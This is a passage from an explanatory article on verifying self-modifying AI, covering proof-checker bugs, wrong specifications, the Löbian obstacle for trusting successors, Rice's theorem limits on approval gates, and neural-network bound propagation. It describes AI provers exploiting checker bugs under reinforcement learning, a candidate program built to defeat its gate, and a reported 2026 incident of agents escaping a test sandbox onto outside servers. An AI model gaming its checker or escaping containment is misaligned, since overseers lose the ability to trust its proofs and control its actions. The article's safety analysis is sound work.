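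The most thorough remedy is to prove the checker itself correct, as Cai and colleagues did with Keel and the MetaRocq project has done for a large part of Rocq's logic. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes, including any that several independent kernels might share. It still assumes that the logic contains no contradiction, which a system cannot prove about its own logic.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

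None of these remedies helps if the statement is wrong. Suppose that the warehouse robot is d metres from the shelf and needs s metres to stop. Someone writes the safety requirement in Lean, using whole numbers, as

d − s ≥ 0.

Every possible planner meets this requirement, including one that drives into the shelf at full speed, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction that would go below zero returns zero. If the robot is 2 metres away and needs 8 to stop, Lean calculates 2 − 8 = 0, and the requirement holds. The error is easy to miss because the requirement looks right, the proof is valid, all the kernels accept it, and the axiom audit finds nothing unusual. Writing the requirement as s ≤ d fixes the problem.

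Such mistakes are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Sometimes the statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume so.

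Automatic audits can find some of these errors. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) planted errors in proofs about games. A separate audit of the statements flagged all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never be met or because they covered no starting states. Lean's kernel could not catch these, since the conclusions did follow from the premises. But the audit missed theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model. Theorems about the wrong version are a particular danger with a self-modifying system, which could submit a valid proof about its predecessor.

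A person therefore has to read the statement, and the difficulty varies enormously. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, although it is easy to forget to exclude zero, which makes the statement false. The theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in its recent AI-written proof. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The requirement that a robot must stop before a shelf is closer to Fermat's Last Theorem, while a requirement that covers most of what an AI system does would probably be closer to the classification theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

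### A proposer trained to pass

A mathematician who submits a proof normally wants it to be correct, but reinforcement learning rewards an AI system for whatever the checker accepts. If the system finds a flaw in the checker, exploiting it earns the same reward as a real proof, so training makes the exploit more frequent. For example, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on a bug in an older version of Lean.

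The danger is greatest when the statement to be proved is false. If a proposed change is unsafe, no real proof of its safety exists, so a longer search can only find a fake one. A system that retries until something passes is then in effect searching for bugs in the gate that checks its proofs. The agent that found two exploits for one Lean bug shows that AI can already succeed at this.

A gate that makes occasional random mistakes might accept one unsafe change in a thousand. But a proposer that can exploit a soundness bug in the gate could get almost every unsafe change accepted, and years of correct decisions by the gate would not reveal that risk.

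The rule that no component should judge its own proposals therefore has to cover the statement being proved as well as the checker, and none of the proposer's code should run in the process that checks the proof. If developers also train the proposer to write proofs, they should use the strictest check available as the reward, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends, so that it doesn't learn shortcuts. They can also have other AI systems attack the checker first, which is how OpenAI found the bugs fixed in 4.34.0.

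Fixing a bug in a proof checker comes too late for some self-modifications. When someone discovers a bug in Lean, mathematicians can recheck their old proofs and withdraw any that fail. But a self-modifying system may by then have been running for weeks on an unsafe version whose proof Lean wrongly accepted, and that version may have built several successors.

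## Can a system trust a successor that reasons as it does?

People found and fixed the bugs in Lean's checker, and people decide whether to trust the logic behind it. A system that changes itself for years without supervision would have to do some of this alone. If it built a successor that finds its own proofs and acts on them, it would need a reason to believe that whatever the successor proves is true.

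*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that a system cannot rely on the most obvious grounds for trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The paper studied *tiling* agents, which approve successors that have similar goals and make decisions the same way. Each successor can then approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

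### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose the warehouse robot may perform an action a only after proving Safe(a), the statement that a keeps v² ≤ 2bd true. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, called a *theory*, T. The notation □φ means "T proves φ". T can express such statements about itself because it includes arithmetic, and numbers can encode formulas and proofs.

The robot considers building a successor with a faster processor but the same theory and rule. Building it is also an action, so the robot first needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. It can't check the successor's actions one by one because, as *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) points out, an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The paper calls reasoning about such a successor in general terms *Vingean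 reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) lists it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

In general terms, the robot can argue as follows:

1. The successor performs a only if T proves Safe(a).
2. If T proves Safe(a), then Safe(a) is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

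The robot relies on T for all its own actions, but it also needs T to prove step 2, which in symbols is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T), the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T.

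Löb's theorem extends this from contradictions to every statement φ:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

The proof uses three facts about □:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
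- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods produce a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ). By the first two facts, T also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with line 1, T proves □L → □φ.
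3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so T proves □L → φ.
4. The formula □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By the first fact, T proves □L. With line 3, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

The argument works for any notion of belief or knowledge that obeys the same three rules and allows self-reference. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, then become inconsistent. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

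### Where the robot gets stuck

Let a be the action "accelerate at full power, ten centimetres from the shelf". For step 2 of its argument, the robot needs T to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(a). Since T can also prove that this action is unsafe, T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove step 2, and the robot can't approve a successor that follows the same rule as the robot.

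The successor is still as safe as the robot if everything T proves is true, but T can't prove that.

The difficulty is that the robot must approve the successor before seeing its proofs. If the successor had already given the robot a proof of Safe(a), the robot could check each line and reach the same conclusion. The same problem arises for the Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the rewritten machine has not yet found.

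### Using a weaker theory each time

A theory can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁.

With this approach, every successor can prove less than its predecessor, even though the changes are meant to make the system more capable. The designer must also choose the number of generations in advance, because the robot that uses T₀ can't approve a successor this way.

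Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power (Weaver, 2013, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*).

Endless trust also has a danger, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to its successor. If every version can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, every version can put it off, and nobody ever presses it, so each version has proved something false. The rule that the robot must never hit the shelf is less exposed to this problem, because a collision would happen at a particular step, under a particular version.

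### Leaving a number unspecified

*Parametric polymorphism* lets every version use the same theory. T gains a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The robot's rule also changes. The robot now performs an action only if T proves that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule.

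If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the successor's proofs cover κ steps, and the new axiom lets the robot rely on them for κ − 1. Building the successor adds one step, which brings the total to κ, so the robot can approve the successor. The successor can approve the next version in the same way.

Löb's theorem does not block this, because when T proves that a statement about κ is provable, it can infer the statement only for κ − 1. If φ does not mention κ, T can derive □φ → φ only by assuming that κ is greater than zero, which it can't prove.

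However, no version can prove that the system will be safe forever, only that it will be safe for κ steps. Someone who accepts the original axioms as true can conclude that such a proof covers any number of steps, because the new axioms hold whatever number κ stands for. The robot can't use this argument because it depends on the soundness of T.

### Reflection in a working proof assistant

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL).

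They used HOL to describe a *model* of HOL, a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's axioms are true. Everything HOL proves is therefore true in this model. They also showed, for a given φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Together, these two results give the principle for that φ.

Gödel's theorem prevents HOL from proving that such a model exists, so they assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. To verify programs that can replace themselves repeatedly, they adapted parametric polymorphism and assumed an infinite hierarchy of these sets.

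The trusted base therefore has to be larger. Many set theorists accept much stronger assumptions, and an engineer would probably consider the brakes a greater risk. But people have to supply the extra assumptions, because HOL can't justify them.

### Replacing proof with probability

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might then be able to trust a successor without being certain that the successor is right.

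*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) proved that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. For example, if a sentence has a probability strictly between 0.7 and 0.8, the system assigns probability 1 to this fact. The system is imprecise only at the boundaries of such intervals. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If G's probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and hence of G. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G was false. Both cases are contradictory, so G must have probability exactly 0.5, and the system is uncertain whether the value is slightly lower. However, computing these probabilities is not feasible.

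*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer can run in principle. It treats mathematical statements as bets whose prices serve as probabilities, and it sets those prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Over time, the method learns to trust its later prices. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction within any computable limit on proof length, though it never proves that they are consistent.

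These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that the method's early beliefs can be almost anything. Before it becomes reliable, a gate that uses this method might approve a dangerous successor.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough in practice, but it doesn't complete an induction over all later versions.

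### Agents with no reason to change

Demski and colleagues study a different form of trust, in which an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. They prove that some agents that maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

The simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy is a table of responses to everything the agent might observe. If a modification would make the robot brake earlier in the next aisle, the robot could instead include earlier braking in its original policy. As long as the environment rewards only behaviour, the robot gains nothing by modifying itself.

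Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a capable agent can't choose every response in one enormous calculation. Another of their theorems covers an agent that makes one decision at a time without knowing what it will choose later, but the theorem requires much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, proposes a weaker condition that only requires the agent's errors in these estimates to average out to zero as it learns.

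Even a realistic version of this theorem would show only that the agent has no incentive to change. The same is true of an agent with a harmful utility function, so the theorem would not provide a gate. It also leaves out a common reason for self-modification, which is to do the same work with less computation. An environment that rewards only behaviour does not reward that saving.

### Does Gödel's theorem forbid self-verification?

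In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that logicians have read too much into Gödel's theorem. His main example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Con(PA) is the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. But PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers counts as the code of such a proof. No real proof is infinitely long, so Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA.

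He replaces it with an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. He then gives a *selector proof* of the series, which pairs a procedure that produces a PA proof of any statement in the series with a PA proof that the procedure always works.

The procedure takes a derivation, finds its most complex formula, and builds a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. The axioms used are true by this definition, and each rule of inference preserves truth, so every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation can't end with it. Truth is the invariant here, as v² ≤ 2bd was for the robot. Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves.

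The result does not remove the robot's difficulty. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends selector proofs to ZF, a standard theory of sets, but notes that they provide no general step from "T proves φ" to φ, which the robot needs. Selector proofs also don't help with a much stronger successor. Artemov reports that PA can't give a selector proof of consistency for any theory that includes both PA and Con(PA).

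It is also unclear what a machine could learn from a selector proof. Grobner describes a procedure that proves every statement in the series even for an inconsistent theory. If the number it receives codes a contradiction, the procedure uses that contradiction to prove whatever it needs. Artemov excludes such procedures by requiring a meaningful mathematical argument behind them, and he points out that the usual reading of Con(PA) also depends on informal judgement. His reply is fair, but it means that the formal certificate is not enough unless someone judges the argument behind it.

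*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the agent's rule instead. The agent asks for a proof that a safety proof will exist, rather than a proof of safety. Anyone who relies on this agent must assume that whenever T proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. A consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false.

### When the gate stays outside

Most proposed gates avoid the obstacle because people have already decided to trust them. Suppose engineers assume that T is sound, as mathematicians assume their axioms, and have a fixed checker verify a proof for every new planner, as in proof-carrying code. Then neither the robot nor its successor has to prove that T is sound.

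The same arrangement can cover a successor that acts on its own proofs. The engineers can require every action to pass through the checker, whichever version of the robot proposes it. The robot then doesn't need a theorem about what its successor will prove. Weaver similarly proposes allowing a second agent to think but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

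Moser and colleagues discuss the Löbian obstacle alongside another of a fixed gate's limits, the undecidability of judging changes. This second limit would remain even if a system could prove its own soundness.

### When a change replaces the gate

Suppose the robot wants a faster checker for the same theory. It doesn't have to prove that the new checker accepts only true statements. It can prove something weaker:

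if the new checker accepts φ, then T proves φ.

This statement compares two methods of checking without asserting that T is sound, so Löb's theorem does not rule out a proof of it. If the engineers trust T, they can let the robot install any checker that comes with such a proof. The robot can replace each new checker in the same way, and everything that any of them accepts still has a proof in T.

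Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, starts with a small, slow proof checker and can switch to a more powerful one after proving that the original rules could prove anything the new one accepts. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) uses HOL4 to prove that Milawa prints only true theorems, down to the machine code that runs it. This proof was done outside Milawa, as Gödel's theorem would suggest. A bug in the first checker would still be serious, since the checker could accept a false proof that a replacement is faithful.

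The same issue arises when the gate delegates proof checking. Suppose it sends its proofs to a faster computer, which replies only "valid". The reply establishes at most that a proof of φ exists, and the gate can't infer φ from that using T alone. If the computer returns the full proof, the gate can check it. If the proof is too long for that, the gate needs evidence that the other computer runs a faithful checker. It also needs a rule that people have approved in advance and that lets it accept such a checker's verdicts.

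The full obstacle returns when the new gate uses a stronger theory T', which adds new axioms to T. If T proved T' consistent, T would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The robot can't justify this change from T, so someone else has to approve the new axioms.

A robot that moves shelves would probably never need new axioms, because the braking proof uses only algebra and a little calculus, which ordinary mathematical theories already cover. A system that did advanced mathematics or had to reason about the soundness of other provers might need a stronger theory, but it could use that theory for research and keep the old one for its safety gate.

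## Can an automatic check accept every good change and no bad one?

Engineers can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by keeping the gate fixed and deciding for themselves which axioms to trust. Even then, no automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly.

### Rice's theorem

The limit comes from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns what a program does (such as never outputting a negative number), not how its code is written (such as having fewer than 100 lines). If some programs have a given property of what programs do and others lack it, no procedure can always determine, in finite time, whether a program has that property. Logicians call such a question *undecidable*.

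Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a perfect checker of route planners existed. Given any program M, an engineer could write a planner that keeps the warehouse robot still while running M, then drives the robot into the shelf at full speed if M halts. This planner is unsafe exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

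*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this argument to show that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. It doesn't rely on Rice's theorem itself, because that theorem covers only the function a program computes, and a collision or a break-in happens during a run.

### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues turn this limit into a result about self-modification. Their gate V compares the current agent p with a candidate q, and a score J measures how good each one really is. J may be impossible to compute. The gate is:

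- *sound* if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p);
- *complete* if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

They prove that no gate that always halts can be both. The proof uses a very simple score: J is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and otherwise J is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q works as follows:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
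3. If V rejects q, output 1.

q can run V on itself because a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can work with a copy of their own code. Since V always halts, so does q. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is no better than p and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected a real improvement and is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result nearly restates Rice's theorem once p is fixed. Their proof adds a concrete candidate that behaves well only if the gate rejects it. This is an extreme case of a familiar problem, in which a system that can predict its evaluator optimises for the verdict instead of the task.

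Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones.

### Searching and flipping coins

A weaker requirement would be for the gate to take a program that lists proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal. Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too, even if the gate has access to the program's code.

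Suppose the list contains one new candidate, followed by endless copies of p. The candidate runs the gate and chooses its output based on which proposal the gate returns. If the gate returns the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has chosen a bad change. Otherwise the candidate outputs 1, and the gate has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict on every candidate with probability at least two thirds. If it always halts, an ordinary program can simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would be both sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out. This result concerns the candidate the gate is most likely to misjudge, not the average error rates that statistical tests estimate.

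A gate that includes human review is not a computable procedure, so these theorems do not apply to it, though people can misjudge changes too.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantees are possible again if the gate measures only what a program does within a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps and return one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one. By this score, the gate is sound and never misses an available improvement.

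The candidate that runs the gate inside itself and does the opposite no longer works. The gate may have to run each proposal for T steps, so it takes longer than T steps itself, and the candidate cannot finish in time and scores 0.

However, the bounded score can rise at every step while the true score falls. Here is the chain of updates that Moser and colleagues use to prove this, for six tasks. The true score counts every task that a version eventually solves, and the bounded score counts only those it solves in time:

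| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Never solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After each update, the program quickly solves one of two tasks that the previous version solved slowly, and fails the other. The gate approves all three updates, although the true score falls by half. None of the programs is trying to fool the gate.

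A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one. They leave open how much damage could build up if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

The problem is smaller when a late answer is useless. If the robot has to choose its speed 20 times a second, a planner that takes a minute to find the right speed has failed, and the gate correctly counts it as a failure. But the robot may run for months, and a one-hour test cannot show what its planner will do in the second month.

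### Sound gates that reject some good changes

The theorems rule out only a check that is both sound and complete. For safety, the useful compromise is a check that never accepts a bad change but sometimes rejects a good one.

Programmers use such gates every day. A type checker prevents errors such as adding 1 to a piece of text. Suppose a program sets x to 5 if 2 + 2 = 4, and to the word "five" otherwise, and then adds 1 to x. This program never fails, but a typical type checker rejects it because the checker doesn't determine which branch will run. The eBPF verifier in Linux also rejects some safe programs.

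A gate that requires proofs also has this limitation. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list everything the gate accepts by trying every possible proof, but no program can list all the real improvements. Listing them would require recognising every p that scores 0, including those that run forever without producing an answer.

A gate that rejects infinitely many good changes might still rarely reject one that somebody wants. A programmer whose code fails a type check can usually rewrite it so that it passes, and an AI system could do the same with a rejected proposal.

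Checking a change is also easier if the proposer explains why it is safe. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem for sound analysis tools and makes precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. In proof-carrying code, the proposer does the harder job by supplying a proof with the change, and the automatic check only has to verify that proof.

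### Limiting what the system can propose

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must handle every program, so designers can avoid its limit by accepting proposals only from a class of programs that are easy to check.

Suppose the robot's successors may change only a table of speed limits, with one limit for each of 200 ranges of distance from the shelf. The rest of the code stays fixed and brakes fully whenever the robot exceeds its limit. For each range, the gate checks that v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the speed limit and d is the shortest distance in the range. After 200 comparisons, it can then accept every table that meets the requirement and reject all others, so the gate is both sound and complete for safety within this class.

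*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version. Designers would start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. This would produce an endless supply of systems that need no separate test for alignment.

They also recommend using only systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. That quickly becomes impractical as L grows, so they suggest a filter as an alternative. A *judge* function checks each output as the system runs, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one it approves.

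The filter works only if every input has at least one acceptable output. The judge must therefore enforce an invariant such as v² ≤ 2bd, where v is speed, b is braking deceleration and d is the distance to the shelf. A rule against hitting the shelf would reject commands only when it was too late to brake.

A language model with a fixed word limit always halts, but an agent that calls it in a loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. This makes questions about the agent's behaviour decidable, but the agent may still be misaligned, and checking it may still take too long.

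### Why tests cannot prove safety

Whatever the class of programs, a claim that a program is safe has a particular logical form:

for every input x and every number of steps s, the program has not violated S after s steps on x.

Logicians call the claim that a program is safe a Π₁ statement, meaning that it makes a checkable claim about each of infinitely many cases. The opposite claim, that the program is unsafe, is a Σ₁ statement, which says that at least one case passes a check. A single bad run proves that the program is unsafe, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the run, but even a million good runs do not prove that the program is safe.

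Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident from July 2026. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

A better attacker would find more of these vulnerabilities in advance. But Kang and Kim prove that any search with a computable limit on its number of attempts will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however well the attacker chooses what to try.

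Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state. In practice, a device with only 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A proof can still be short because it does not have to check each case separately. An invariant reduces a claim about infinitely many runs to a few claims about a single state or step, which an engineer can prove from the code.

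Tests can also settle infinitely many cases if a proof about the program's structure supports them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with rules that depend only on the last three binary digits of a number. Each rule uses some of these digits and outputs whether an odd number of them are 1. Testing the numbers 1, 2 and 4, which each contain a single 1 in binary, shows which digits the rule uses and so settles its answer for every whole number. Testing 3, 5 and 6 does not, because two different rules can agree on all three and disagree on 1.

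Lu proves that no procedure can always find, from the code of arbitrary programs, a set of tests sufficient to tell them apart, even when there are only two programs. Such a set is straightforward to use once someone has supplied it and shown that it is sufficient.

A search for a proof of safety may fail, and some safe programs have no such proof in a given theory. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system that contains AI agents so that it is proved safe before deployment, rather than building it first and looking for a proof later.

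### Is alignment unverifiable in principle?

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions from the same theorems. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would then require simulating all these programs and inputs, which is impossible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

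*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), seems to answer such arguments correctly. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Großmann (2026) considers general guarantees of alignment infeasible, but even so, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes these theorems as worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

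*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at the same time. Part of the argument is that checking even simple properties of neural networks exactly can take exponentially long in the worst case. Agarwal acknowledges that this difficulty applies to today's language models but Rice's theorem does not, because the models have limited context and finite precision.

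The other part of the argument is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal gives the example of a program that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them. The argument assumes that the verifier can observe the program's behaviour but not read its code, because a verifier that could read the code would only have to compare θ with 0.05.

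*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) makes the broadest claim. In the part about systems that do not change, Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem remains even on finite hardware. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. The theorem does not rule out checking particular systems or proving particular statements. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could exhaustively examine any one finite system, though this might take far too long. A particular statement may also have a proof that covers all sizes at once, as a proof about a sorting program covers lists of every length.

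In the part of the paper on evolving systems, Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a function Φ that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status after Φ" and assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which a sound gate would prevent. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if designers restrict Φ to suitable changes, but counts this as sacrificing some capacity for self-improvement.

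The paper concludes from this theorem that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The robot with the table of speed limits is a counterexample, since it can keep changing how it drives while every version maintains v² ≤ 2bd. Gumbau Mezquita would call this robot narrow, because the paper treats unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general. But a system that has to submit its changes to a gate could still do a very wide range of tasks.

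The paper also argues that supervising one AI system with another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises. This is plausible if the supervisor must predict the other system's behavior itself. It does not hold for proof checking, since Necula and Lee's proof checker was only five pages of C and could check proofs no matter how capable the system that produced them.

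A final theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. If such a verifier always approves a system that behaves correctly on those inputs, it will approve every system in some sequence of unsafe systems. Each of these systems behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. A proof checker could reject them, because the rule that makes them misbehave is in their code. The theorem is more worrying for large neural networks, whose weights are so hard to interpret that evaluators rely mainly on tests of behaviour.

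## What can be proved about an agent whose weights and code keep changing?

A neural network is hard to interpret, but it is still a program made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so engineers can try to prove something about its outputs directly. Or they can treat the network as untrusted and prove that the program around it is safe whatever the network outputs. When an agent modifies itself through training, its weights change. A proof about the network covers only the weights it was made for, but a proof about the surrounding program may not depend on the weights at all.

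### Bounding what a network can output

Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes deliver b = 1 metre per second every second, and a tiny network with two neurons chooses its speed v when the shelf is between 2 and 5 metres away:

h₁ = max(0, d − 3)

h₂ = max(0, d − 4)

v = 1 + h₁ − h₂

At 2 metres, v² ≤ 2bd allows a speed of 2, so proving that v ≤ 2 for every distance in the range is enough.

*Bound propagation* calculates limits on each neuron, layer by layer. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so v is at most 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. That bound is too high to prove the property because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs at 5 metres, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only up to 4 metres.

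Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, using straight lines as limits. Over this range, h₁ ≤ ⅔(d − 2) and h₂ ≥ ⅔(d − 4). Together these give

v ≤ 1 + ⅔(d − 2) − ⅔(d − 4) = 2⅓.

This is closer but still too high. The tool then splits the problem into cases, a method known as *branch and bound*. If d ≤ 3, both neurons output 0 and v = 1. If d ≥ 3, then h₁ is exactly d − 3 and h₂ is at least d − 4, so v ≤ 2. These two cases cover every distance, so the proof is complete. A larger network may need many more splits, and each one can double the number of cases.

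### Reusing a proof after an update

Suppose training now changes the last line of the network to v = 1 + h₁ − 0.75h₂. The speed at 5 metres is then 2.25, so the property no longer holds. If training instead changes the line to v = 1 + h₁ − 1.25h₂, the property still holds, and the tool can prove it by recalculating the limits with the old split at 3 metres.

*Incremental verification* keeps the splits that worked for the old network and tries them first on the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The method suits small updates, such as storing the weights at lower precision. After a large update, the old splits may be in the wrong places.

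Even with these savings, someone has to verify the network again after every update. An engineer could avoid that by approving a whole region of weights at once, but this requires a limit on how much the network's behaviour can change within the region.

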